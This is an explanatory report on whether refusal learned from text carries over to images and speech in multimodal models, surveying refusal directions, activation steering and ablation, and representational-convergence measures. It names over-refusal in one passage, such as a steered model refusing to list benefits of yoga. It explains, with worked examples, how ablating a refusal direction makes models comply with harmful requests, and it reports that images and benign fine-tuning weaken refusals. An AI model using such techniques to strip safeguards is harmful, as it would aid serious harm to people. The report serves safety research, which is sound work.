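# Whether safety behaviour learned in text carries over to images and audio when their representations converge

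## What a shared representation is, and what it means for a safety property to carry over

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, usually text together with images, video or audio. Most are built around a large language model, a network that writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Before release, developers give the language model safety training, mostly with written examples, which among other things teaches it to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Whether it still refuses when the same request arrives as a photograph or a recording is a practical question for anyone who deploys these systems, and also a question about how neural networks store what they learn.

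Networks trained on images, on sound and on text arrange concepts in partly similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured that these networks are converging on a common model of the world, since a photograph and its caption record the same scene. If this convergence puts a picture of a bomb and a written description of one in the same place inside a model, a refusal learned for the description might also cover the picture with little extra training. Whether it does depends largely on what "the same place" means and on how the rest of the model processes inputs represented there.

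### Activations, layers and directions

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The lists are long: 1,536 to 5,120 numbers per token in the language models that Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared with vision models. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out in their survey of research on the insides of models, the vector at layer ℓ is a running total:

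h(ℓ) = h(0) + the updates from layers 1 to ℓ

Researchers call this total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributes part of each update, and a block that works on each token separately contributes the other part. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

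Because the total is a plain sum, an experimenter can add a vector to it or subtract one, then see what the model writes. A single number in the list rarely stands for anything a person could name, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector, and the projection of an activation onto it (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum the results) measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts for which it fails.

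### Encoder, adapter and backbone

A language model can't take in an image directly, so an encoder first cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. These vectors have the wrong length and coordinates for the language model, so a small trained adapter (called a projector in many papers) converts them. The language model, or backbone, then processes the converted vectors in one sequence with the text tokens. *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this three-part design as the one modern vision-language models have converged on. Audio models commonly use the same design with a speech encoder.

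In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only a 50-million-parameter adapter between them. The combined model correctly answered 56.8% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, compared with 42.3% when the researchers withheld the pictures. Image and text tokens become more similar as they pass through the frozen language model. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) starts at 0.02, rises to 0.46 within the first dozen layers and reaches 0.91 at layer 77. Because this measure compares averages, it doesn't show whether a harmful image is represented close to harmful text in particular.

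Freezing the backbone throughout is unusual today. Developers commonly train the adapter alone first and then tune the system on instructions that involve images, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Lee and colleagues note that developers build most current vision-language models by updating the encoder and language model together. Some developers go further and mix images into training from the beginning. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples of this early-fusion approach, though *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) says most developers still join separately trained parts. The distinction matters for safety because an early-fusion model never had a finished text-only backbone to which images were added later.

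### Two ways for representations to agree

"Shared representation" covers two situations that are easy to run together.

In one, researchers take networks that never had any contact, such as an image encoder trained only on images and a language model trained only on text, and find that they agree. Agree on what? Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input, and characterise it by the similarities it induces:

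K(i, j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j)

Two networks are aligned when their tables of similarities resemble each other. If both place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "truck", they are aligned on those three things, whatever the individual numbers are. Herbst and colleagues used one of several measures that score alignment and found that some separately trained pairs of vision and language models match more closely than the two halves of CLIP, a model whose developers trained it on captioned images to make the halves match. Those pairs still match much less closely than two vision models or two language models do.

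Two networks can agree in this way and still use different coordinates. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a second network's activations are the first network's rotated by ninety degrees. The similarities between activations are the same in both networks, so a score based on them is perfect. But the direction (3, 4) in the first network corresponds to (−4, 3) in the second, and these are at right angles because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. An experimenter who copied a refusal direction unchanged from one network to the other would therefore push activations in an irrelevant direction. Transferring the direction requires a map between the two spaces, which is the idea behind stitching networks together.

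The other situation is a single multimodal model, in which an adapter is trained to put image vectors into the same residual stream as text vectors, so both pass through the same layers. A direction computed from text already has the right number of dimensions and the right coordinates, so an experimenter can apply it to an image input without any map. It is still uncertain where the image's activation sits relative to the text's.

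The two situations overlap in practice. The encoders inside multimodal models are commonly CLIP or its relative SigLIP, as *MS-Resampler* (2026) points out, and these have already learned from pairs of images and text. So a successful transfer inside one multimodal model is weak evidence that separately trained networks would share such a representation. Similar tables of similarities in two separately trained networks are also weak evidence of how a particular backbone will process an image.

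### Refusal and the refusal direction

Here, a safety property is a regular feature of a model's behaviour or internals that developers rely on to prevent harm. Refusal is the main example, because researchers can both count it and manipulate it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) defines an ideally safe model as one that refuses every unsafe query and answers every safe one. Without the second condition, a model that refused everything would count as ideally safe despite being useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

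Multimodal models mostly get their refusals from the language model they are built on. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that this is because the mainstream training that attached vision to language models at the time included no extra safety training and few harmful examples. D'Incà and colleagues add that unsafe multimodal data is harder to collect than unsafe text. Text is therefore the obvious candidate for the source of any refusal of images.

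Where in the backbone does refusal live? The standard starting point is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after each instruction. For each layer and token position they computed one vector:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

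Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so r is also roughly the difference between refused and answered requests. The vector was chosen from many candidates because it did the most to switch refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two numbers per activation. Say a model refuses two requests, whose activations are (4, 5) and (6, 5), and answers two others, at (1, 1) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). The refusal direction is their difference:

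r = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

Its length is 5, so the same direction at length one is u = (0.6, 0.8). The refused average projects onto u at 7 and the answered average at 2. A new request with activation (5, 4) projects at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, much nearer to the refused average than to the answered one.

Two interventions follow. Steering adds a direction to the activation: (1, 1), an answered request, becomes (1, 1) + (3, 4) = (4, 5), which is exactly where one of the refused requests sat. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

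x′ = x − (x · u) u

For the new request this gives (5, 4) − 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96), whose projection onto u is zero. In the real experiments, Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, and the models complied with harmful instructions they had previously refused. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

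Later work suggests that the single-direction account of refusal is too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, unsupported tasks and questions too vague to answer. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. Ablation was more selective. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that models decline for other reasons. A refusal direction is therefore best thought of as one way to control refusal, and there may be others.

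### Three strengths of carrying over

Claims that safety "transfers" between modalities range from modest to very strong. Three versions need separating.

1. **Reading.** A probe trained in one modality detects harm in another. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the request.
2. **Control.** A direction found in one modality changes what the model does when researchers add or ablate it on inputs from another.
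3. **Unaided refusal.** The model refuses harmful requests equally in both modalities, with no steering and no safety training in the second one.

When networks are trained separately, reading and control both first require a map between the networks' representations. Unaided refusal hardly applies to an image encoder on its own, because it doesn't generate answers and so can't refuse.

The two-number model shows how the three can differ. In this example, its later layers produce a refusal whenever the second number is above 3, which fits all four of the original requests. A probe trained on those requests labels any input harmful if its first number is above 3.5, which fits them equally well. The text data doesn't reveal that the probe and the model depend on different numbers. We then attach three different adapters, each of which places one harmful and one harmless image as follows.

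| Adapter | Harmful image | Harmless image | Text probe | After adding r once | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, −9) | (2, −9) | right on both | answers both | answers both |
| B | (6, 1) | (2, 1) | right on both | refuses both | answers both |
| C | (6, 5) | (2, 1) | right on both | refuses both | refuses only the harmful one |

With adapter A, harm can be read perfectly from the representation, but adding the text direction r once does not produce a refusal, because images in general have too low a second number. This is an extreme case of a modality shift. Adding r four times would cross the threshold, but it would also raise the harmful image's first number to 18, when no text request went above 6. Adapter B gives control without unaided refusal, since the model refuses the harmful image when r is added but answers it otherwise. Adding r also makes the model refuse the harmless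 image, so control does not guarantee that it refuses only harmful ones. Only adapter C gives the behaviour a developer would want.

In real models too, a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones may have little effect on refusal, even within one modality. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken requests and measured its tendency to open an answer with a refusing word. At layer 8, projection onto a fitted direction ranked harmful clips above harmless ones at least 99.7% of the time, but ablating that direction changed the tendency by only about 0.1. The same operation at layer 16 changed it by 7.1. Ablation at layers 8 to 15 together changed it by 6.0. Later layers may compensate for ablation at a single layer, but ablation at layer 15 alone also has a large effect, so the test does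 not settle whether they do.

A probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that both the probe and the model depended on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In vision models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some activations changed the answer, even though a probe recovered little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that nothing carries over.

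Control in the full sense means that the model's written answer changes, not just its lean towards a refusing first word. That lean is convenient to measure, but Foo and Lee found that it can move a long way while the answer stays safe. Ablation shifted the lean by a similar amount in two speech models, Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

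Xu and colleagues tested unaided refusal by giving Qwen-VL-Chat pictures of guns and, separately, captions of the same pictures, and asking it to describe the content. It avoided a toxic response for 86.9% of the captions and 5.7% of the images. The low figure for images is not alarming by itself, since describing a photograph of a gun is hardly dangerous. The gap matters because the captions and images were meant to have the same content. If the two figures had matched, it would still have been necessary to check whether the developers had trained the model to refuse harmful pictures, because such a model could score equally well in both modalities without any safety behaviour carrying over from text.

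## Three answers to the question and the points on which they disagree

Refusal learned from text sometimes extends to images and speech and sometimes doesn't, and researchers have offered three explanations. On the shared-structure view, a multimodal model already represents harm in much the same way whatever the input, so developers only need to make use of that representation. On the common-backbone view, safety carries over only as far as training has brought images or sound into the internal states on which the language model's refusals depend. On the separate-training view, agreement between modalities is too coarse, or varies too much with a model's design, to rely on, so each modality needs its own safety training and tests. The labels are this report's, and some of the researchers' results support more than one view.

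### Why networks might converge

The convergence hypothesis offers a general reason to expect shared structure. Huh and colleagues argue for it in a position paper, where they describe three pressures that should push networks towards similar representations.

Each task a network is trained on rules out some ways of representing the inputs. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so two networks with broad training are more likely to end up with similar ones. If there is a best representation, two large networks can also both reach it even if their designs differ, whereas two small ones may both miss it and settle on different approximations. A very large network could still fit the same data in countless convoluted ways, but Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that this preference strengthens with size.

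The pressures toward convergence apply to networks that must do many things well. Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems, for which a shortcut may work better than an accurate picture of the world. Refusal looks more like a special purpose, because developers teach it late in training and a network can predict text or images well without it. The pressures therefore give some reason to expect different networks to represent bombs similarly, but much less reason to expect them to share a refusal to help build one.

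Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each modality records every event in its own way, with exactly one picture and one sentence per event. A network learns by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network produces vectors whose similarity is, up to a constant,

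K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies. This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Because pictures and sentences match events one to one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do. Networks trained separately on pictures and on sentences therefore learn the same table of similarities.

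The one-to-one condition matters a great deal. Suppose that knife attacks, cooking with a knife and ambulances each make up 10% of events. Attacks and ambulances form 5% of nearby pairs, five times the 1% expected by chance, while cooking and ambulances form only 1%. The two knife scenes look different in pictures, so a network trained on pictures learns a similarity to ambulances of log 5 ≈ 1.6 for attacks and log 1 = 0 for cooking. If the text describes both scenes as "a person with a knife", that phrase covers 20% of events and forms 6% of nearby pairs with ambulances, three times the 2% expected by chance. A network trained on the text learns a single similarity of log 3 ≈ 1.1 for both scenes and so loses the distinction between attacks and cooking, which is the one that matters for safety.

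Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They suggest that the information two signals share and the capacity of each network together cap how far the networks can agree, but they leave open whether the cap matters in practice. Some measured agreement may also have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models and found that randomly initialised models agreed more than trained ones on centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how closely two networks' tables of similarities match. The three pressures can't explain the agreement between untrained models, because they act only during training.

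*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that different modalities have a common structure from the stronger claims that this structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. The shared-structure view requires only the first claim for a refusal to carry over from text to images today. Growth would matter for forecasts, because it suggests that safety will carry over better in larger models. Accuracy hardly matters, because a refusal could still pass between text and image networks that represented weapons inaccurately in the same way.

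*Reality and Practice* likewise accepts the findings of convergence and rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the mathematics compares only relations between items, and that human practice links vision and language. This reading may suit safety better than the Platonic one, since what counts as harmful depends heavily on what people do with things. Applying it to safety, however, extends the argument beyond the paper's own subject.

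Huh and colleagues inferred that translating between aligned representations should take only a simple function, that image data should help train language models and vice versa, and that larger models may hallucinate and amplify bias less. They drew no conclusion about refusal or safety training, but others connected their hypothesis to safety. The LessWrong essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* sceptically describes an optimistic view that links it to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which any capable intelligence will discover the same natural categories. If so, an AI's concepts would resemble human ones and the AI would be easier to align. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, reports similar hopes but also quotes the researcher Gröger, who warns that models may still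 differ significantly in how they represent the world globally, and that this matters for alignment and for multimodal systems.

### Shared structure that developers only need to reach

D'Incà and colleagues argue for shared structure inside multimodal models that have a single backbone. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Safety training on text leaves the backbone with a refusal direction.
2. Harmful images and videos differ from harmless ones along this direction, in the same sense as harmful and harmless text.
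3. A component common to all images hides much of the difference, so simply strengthening the direction makes the model refuse harmless images too.
4. Developers can therefore subtract the common component, strengthen what remains, and obtain refusals of harmful images without collecting any harmful images.

D'Incà and colleagues conclude that current models "already possess substantial, yet underutilized, safety capabilities". If they are right, a direction computed from text should work on kinds of input for which nobody has gathered safety data, provided that the intervention is made at a suitable layer and strength and the backbone already has a usable refusal direction. They acknowledge that subtracting a common component is an approximation, and that some over-refusal remains.

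They do not cite Huh and colleagues, so the link to convergence is an inference, though a natural one. If an image encoder and a language model already have similar tables of similarities, a simple adapter could place harmful images near harmful text, which would explain step 2. But training on captioned images could also have put them there.

### Safety that depends on the backbone's internal states

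Xu and colleagues expected a model that aligns vision and language in a common space to apply its safety mechanism to both, but found that it largely didn't. According to their explanation, the safety mechanism operates at particular layers of the backbone, and whether it operates depends on the activations there. Ordinary multimodal training, they say, fails to make an image's activations at those layers match those of text with the same meaning, so the layers process the image incorrectly and don't trigger a refusal.

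Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to training that rewards a correct written answer about an image and ignores the internal states that produced it. A model can learn to describe a gun accurately without representing the picture the way it would represent a sentence about a gun. To close the gap, they add a term to the training objective that rewards similarity between an image's activations and its caption's at every layer. This view predicts that models will refuse more harmful images as the two sets of activations become more similar at the layers that matter for refusal, even if developers add no safety training on images.

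D'Incà and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both describe image activations as displaced from text, so it is worth being exact about where they differ. Write the activation for an image as

h(image) = h(matching text) + m + e

where m is the modality shift, the same for every image, and e is the displacement peculiar to this one. In the earlier two-number example, refused requests had an average projection of 7 onto the refusal direction and answered requests had an average of 2. If m raises every image by 6, a harmful image lands at 13 and a harmless one at 8. By the standard of the text averages both look harmful, but subtracting 6 puts both right. Suppose instead that there is no common shift, and e raises the harmless image by 6 while leaving the harmful one alone. They land at 8 and 7, in the wrong order, and no constant correction can fix that.

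D'Incà and colleagues' method works only if e is small along the refusal direction. Xu and colleagues' explanation, that the layers represent the image's meaning incorrectly, fits a large e better and suggests retraining as the remedy. Part of their evidence is that the activations for images and matching text have low similarity, but either m or e could cause this.

The common-backbone view also fits Foo and Lee's findings on speech. They asked whether a model's refusal of spoken requests comes from its speech components or is inherited from the text language model, and they found that a direction fitted on text alone also worked on audio. They note that their tests identify the activations that the tendency to refuse depends on, but not where the model computes refusal. Their clips were also word-for-word readings of written requests, so the model may form an internal transcript and then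 handle the request as text. If it does, speech is an unusually easy case for transfer from text, because a photograph usually has no wording to recover.

Neither paper argues against convergence. The claim that safety behaviour carries over because of a common backbone, and not because of convergence in general, is an inference from their accounts. A supporter of convergence could reply that adapters can map images into the backbone's states only because the representations of the image encoder and the language model were already largely similar.

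### Agreement that is too coarse or too dependent on design

The argument from coarseness starts with a finding by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, that separately trained image and text encoders agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. An image encoder may place a photograph of a car closest to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model places its caption closest to a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are reasonable, and networks within each modality largely agree with one another about such details.

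Koepke and colleagues make no claim about safety. Applying their finding to safety requires the further premise that harmful items and their harmless lookalikes often belong to the same broad category, as a kitchen knife and a knife at someone's throat do. If text and image representations agree only about broad categories, a boundary learned from text may fall in the wrong place among images. This is not established. Some harmful material, such as gore, may differ from harmless material even at the level of broad categories. The encoders in their study also had no joint training, whereas a multimodal model learns from captioned images, which could supply some of the missing detail.

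The argument from design draws on evidence from multimodal models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) argues that audio models' refusal of harmful spoken requests is fragile because they inherit it from text training and developers never reinforce it with harmful audio. Further training on harmless recordings often weakened refusal, and the kind of recording that weakened it most depended on how each model's encoder and adapter transformed sound. The paper concludes that safety tests should account for modality and that alignment methods should be specific to a model's architecture.

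That conclusion is weaker than the claim that every modality needs its own safety training. One remedy that Roh and colleagues tested, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, restored most of the lost refusals of spoken requests. The success of a text instruction is hard to explain under a strong version of the separate-training view.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for images. They compared defences that subtract a direction from a model's activations and found that none was best for every model family. They recommend calibrating separately for each family. The modality-shift direction from one model recovered essentially no refusals when they used it in another.

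This transfer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single pair of models, chosen because their activations have the same length. A direction copied between networks can also fail even if their tables of similarities are identical, as the rotation example showed. The result therefore supports calibrating for each family in practice, but it is little evidence about whether a suitable map could carry the direction across. Yin and colleagues also found that the text refusal direction partly overlaps with the modality shift at every model and layer they tested, which is some evidence against the view that refusal in text and the effect of images are unrelated.

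### Four disputed points

The three views lead to different predictions on four points. Some of the predictions below go beyond what the researchers wrote, especially those about separately trained networks.

| Disputed point | Shared structure | Common backbone | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is agreement fine enough to separate harmful items from harmless lookalikes? | Yes, after correcting for the modality shift | Only where training has matched the new modality to text in detail | No, agreement mostly stops at broad categories |
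| Does shared geometry give causal control? | Yes, and a simple map should extend control to other models | Yes within one backbone, at the layers on which refusal depends; similar geometry alone is not enough | Unreliably, with fresh calibration for each model family |
| Does carrying over come from convergence or from a common backbone? | Convergence contributes, so some carrying over should appear between separately trained networks | The backbone, so carrying over should change with the way developers train the adapter | Neither is dependable, and results should vary with architecture |
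| Is recognising harm enough to refuse it? | Nearly, since strengthening the existing signal should produce refusal | Yes, if the recognition takes the form that the safety layers respond to in text | No, a model can recognise harm and still answer |

The result of a test on lookalikes depends heavily on which items it uses. A test that compares gore with landscapes would favour every view that expects safety to carry over, because even coarse agreement would be enough to pass it. Overall scores of agreement between encoders can't resolve the disagreement either, because they average over everything the networks represent, and the modalities could agree unusually well or unusually badly on harm.

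Similarity between models' representations doesn't always go with control over their behaviour. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) studies displacement directions that models share, and uses them to explain existing methods of transferring knowledge and to design a new one. A refusal direction is itself a displacement, so this work gives the shared-structure view some support. *Convergence Without Understanding* counts against that view because it reports language models that reason differently despite having similar representations. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks function alike although their internal representations don't match, so low similarity wouldn't rule out control.

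Of the four points, why safety behaviour carries over is probably the hardest to establish, because most multimodal models combine a common backbone with an encoder that has already learned from captions. To help settle it, researchers could keep the encoder and backbone fixed and vary only how they train the adapter. If refusal of images changed a great deal, that would favour the common-backbone view. They could also use only harmless examples to fit a map between networks that were not trained together, then check whether a refusal direction still works after passing through the map. If it did, that would be hard to explain without some form of convergence.

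The shared-structure view has to allow that a model may recognise a harmful request without refusing it. D'Incà and colleagues treat an activation's projection onto the refusal direction as an estimate of the model's implicit belief about safety, and they amplify it because the original signal often failed to produce a refusal. Roh and colleagues go further and argue that their audio models still detected harmful requests after training had suppressed refusal. The common-backbone view is consistent with both findings only if the recognition that a probe can read is distinct from recognition in the form that triggers refusal. To test that distinction, researchers would need to measure recognition and refusal on the same inputs, then change one and see whether the other changes too.

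## How far separately trained image, sound and text encoders agree

Agreement between separately trained encoders shows how much convergence alone might help a safety behaviour carry over, before anyone trains an adapter. Researchers measure this agreement by running photographs through an image encoder and their captions through a language model, then checking whether items that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. The result depends heavily on how close items must be to count as close together.

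### Two measures of agreement

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares short lists. For each item, a researcher finds the k closest items in network A and the k closest in network B, and counts how many appear on both lists:

score = average over all items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in network A, N_B(i) is the same for network B, and the bars denote the number of items the two sets share. A score of 1 means the two sets match for every item. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) on n items by chance.

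The table uses six captioned photographs, three with knives and three with dogs. It gives each item's nearest neighbour in an imaginary image encoder, which groups pictures by appearance, and in an imaginary language model, which groups captions by subject.

| Item | Nearest image | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef slicing onions | Robber with a knife | Knife on a board | no |
| Robber with a knife | Chef slicing onions | Knife on a board | no |
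| Knife on a board | Chef slicing onions | Chef slicing onions | yes |
| Puppy running | Greyhound running | Puppy asleep | no |
| Greyhound running | Puppy running | Puppy running | yes |
| Puppy asleep | Puppy running | Puppy running | yes |

With k = 1, three of the six match, so the score is 0.5, compared with 0.2 by chance. With k = 2, if each item's two nearest neighbours in both networks are the other two in its group, every list matches and the score is 1, although neither network has changed. The networks agree completely on which scenes involve knives, but much less on which other knife scene each one most resembles.

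Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities at once:

CKA(A, B) = Σ A′(i, j) B′(i, j) / √[ Σ A′(i, j)² × Σ B′(i, j)² ]

A′ and B′ are the two networks' tables of similarities, shifted so that every row and column averages zero, and the sums run over all pairs of items. CKA is much like a correlation and equals 1 when the shifted tables are proportional. Suppose that in both networks each item has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to anything in the other group, and that the three pairs within a group have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, from closest to furthest. CKA for the six items is then 0.99, because the gap between knives and dogs is much larger than the differences within each group. Two networks with a CKA close to 1 can therefore still disagree about whether a chef with a knife is more like a robber or a chopping board.

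### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, and compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each item across models. They found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbour lists matched those of image encoders, in a roughly linear relationship. Better image encoders also matched language models more closely. CLIP encoders, which had learned from captions, matched language models more closely than the other image encoders did, but lost some of that agreement after further training to sort images into fixed categories.

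The scores were low. On the same 1,024 pairs, Koepke and colleagues measured a score of 0.135 between the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. The agreement is clearly too high to be luck, but the two models still arrange the pairs very differently.

Koepke and colleagues then kept the 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the pool in which each network searched for neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia images and then to 15 million images from the web. With the pool of 15 million, the score fell to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one neighbour.

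Two image encoders, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the same enlarged pools. Agreement collapsed only in comparisons between images and text, so pool size alone apparently does not explain the drop.

The image encoder and the language model probably agreed more in small pools because there were few alternatives. If a pool holds only two photographs of cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in almost any sensible network. As the pool grew from 1,024 to a million, the average similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91, so its matches became much closer. The language model's matches also improved, but they were usually different from DINOv2's. Most of the matches the two models still shared in the largest pools were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed.

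When k was instead set at one per cent of the pool, so that the neighbourhood grew with it, the score stayed steady. One per cent of 1,024 items is about ten, the number Huh and colleagues used, while one per cent of 15 million is 150,000. Two networks can match on neighbourhoods that large by grouping cars with cars and beaches with beaches, without agreeing on anything finer. In a pool of a million, the link between agreement and the strength of the language model likewise disappeared with ten neighbours and came back with ten thousand.

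*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. As the set grew from 256 images to 16,384, the median score between image encoders and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores between pairs of image encoders fell too, but less steeply. Their median rate of decline implies that they kept about two fifths of their score over the same range, compared with about a tenth for the image–text pairs. In a follow-up with text encoders built to represent whole sentences, a preregistered test (with predictions and rules recorded in advance) confirmed that scores hold steady when k grows with the set, at least for k of 10 and 100.

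Absolute scores also depend on which layer the researcher measures. Shi and colleagues raised the median score on 1,024 images from 0.043 to 0.144 just by taking image features from the last layer instead of the middle one. A low score from a single layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks' representations differ.

Koepke and colleagues tried to separate broad from fine agreement more directly with ImageNet, whose images are sorted into classes. They gave each image a long machine-written caption and compared image–text agreement with agreement between two image encoders. Measured by CKA, image–text agreement was 83–92% of the agreement between the image encoders. The figure dropped to 51–58% when they instead ranked all the distances between items and correlated the rankings. Agreement was highest when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each network,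 and fell as they added the rest.

In one of their results, agreement on ranked distances within a single ImageNet class reached 77–85% of the image encoders' level. The networks therefore order pictures of the same kind of thing in fairly similar ways, even if they rarely choose the same nearest neighbour in a large pool. "Coarse but not fine" is a fair summary of the trend with pool size, but there is still considerable agreement within a category.

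### Correcting for chance

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is that CKA is well above zero even for pure noise when the vectors have many dimensions and the researcher tests few items, and it grows with the number of dimensions. In the Wikipedia comparison, some vectors had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. The neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on k and n, not on the number of dimensions.

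The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks of 32 and 24 layers give 768 comparisons, so some will score high by chance, and the number of comparisons grows with depth.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores unrelated data would produce. They take a high threshold t from these shuffled scores, usually one that only 5% of them exceed, and rescale the real score s:

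corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on distances or the overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

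Koepke and colleagues object to calling the agreement that survives correction "local". Ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about one per cent of the set, the same proportion at which they found that neighbours reflect broad categories. They argue that this agreement and the global agreement, which mostly doesn't survive correction, are both measures of the same coarse overlap.

Shi and colleagues tested the Aristotelian pattern in experiments published in October 2026, again using decision rules fixed in advance. With eight language models, the overall verdict was "pattern absent". Adding two larger LLaMA models changed it to "partial", and adding one more OpenLLaMA model made it inconclusive. The results by model family are more informative. Each number below is a rank correlation between a model's size and its score, averaged over 17 image encoders.

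| Family | Sizes | Neighbour score, raw → corrected | CKA at best layers, raw → corrected | Corrected CKA at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → −0.02 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 0.68 → −0.85 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.80 |

In three families the correction removed or reversed the CKA trend, as Gröger and colleagues would expect. In Pythia the trend survived, contrary to Shi and colleagues' preregistered prediction of a drop. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, corrected CKA still tended to rise with size in every family (last column), which fits poorly with the Aristotelian view.

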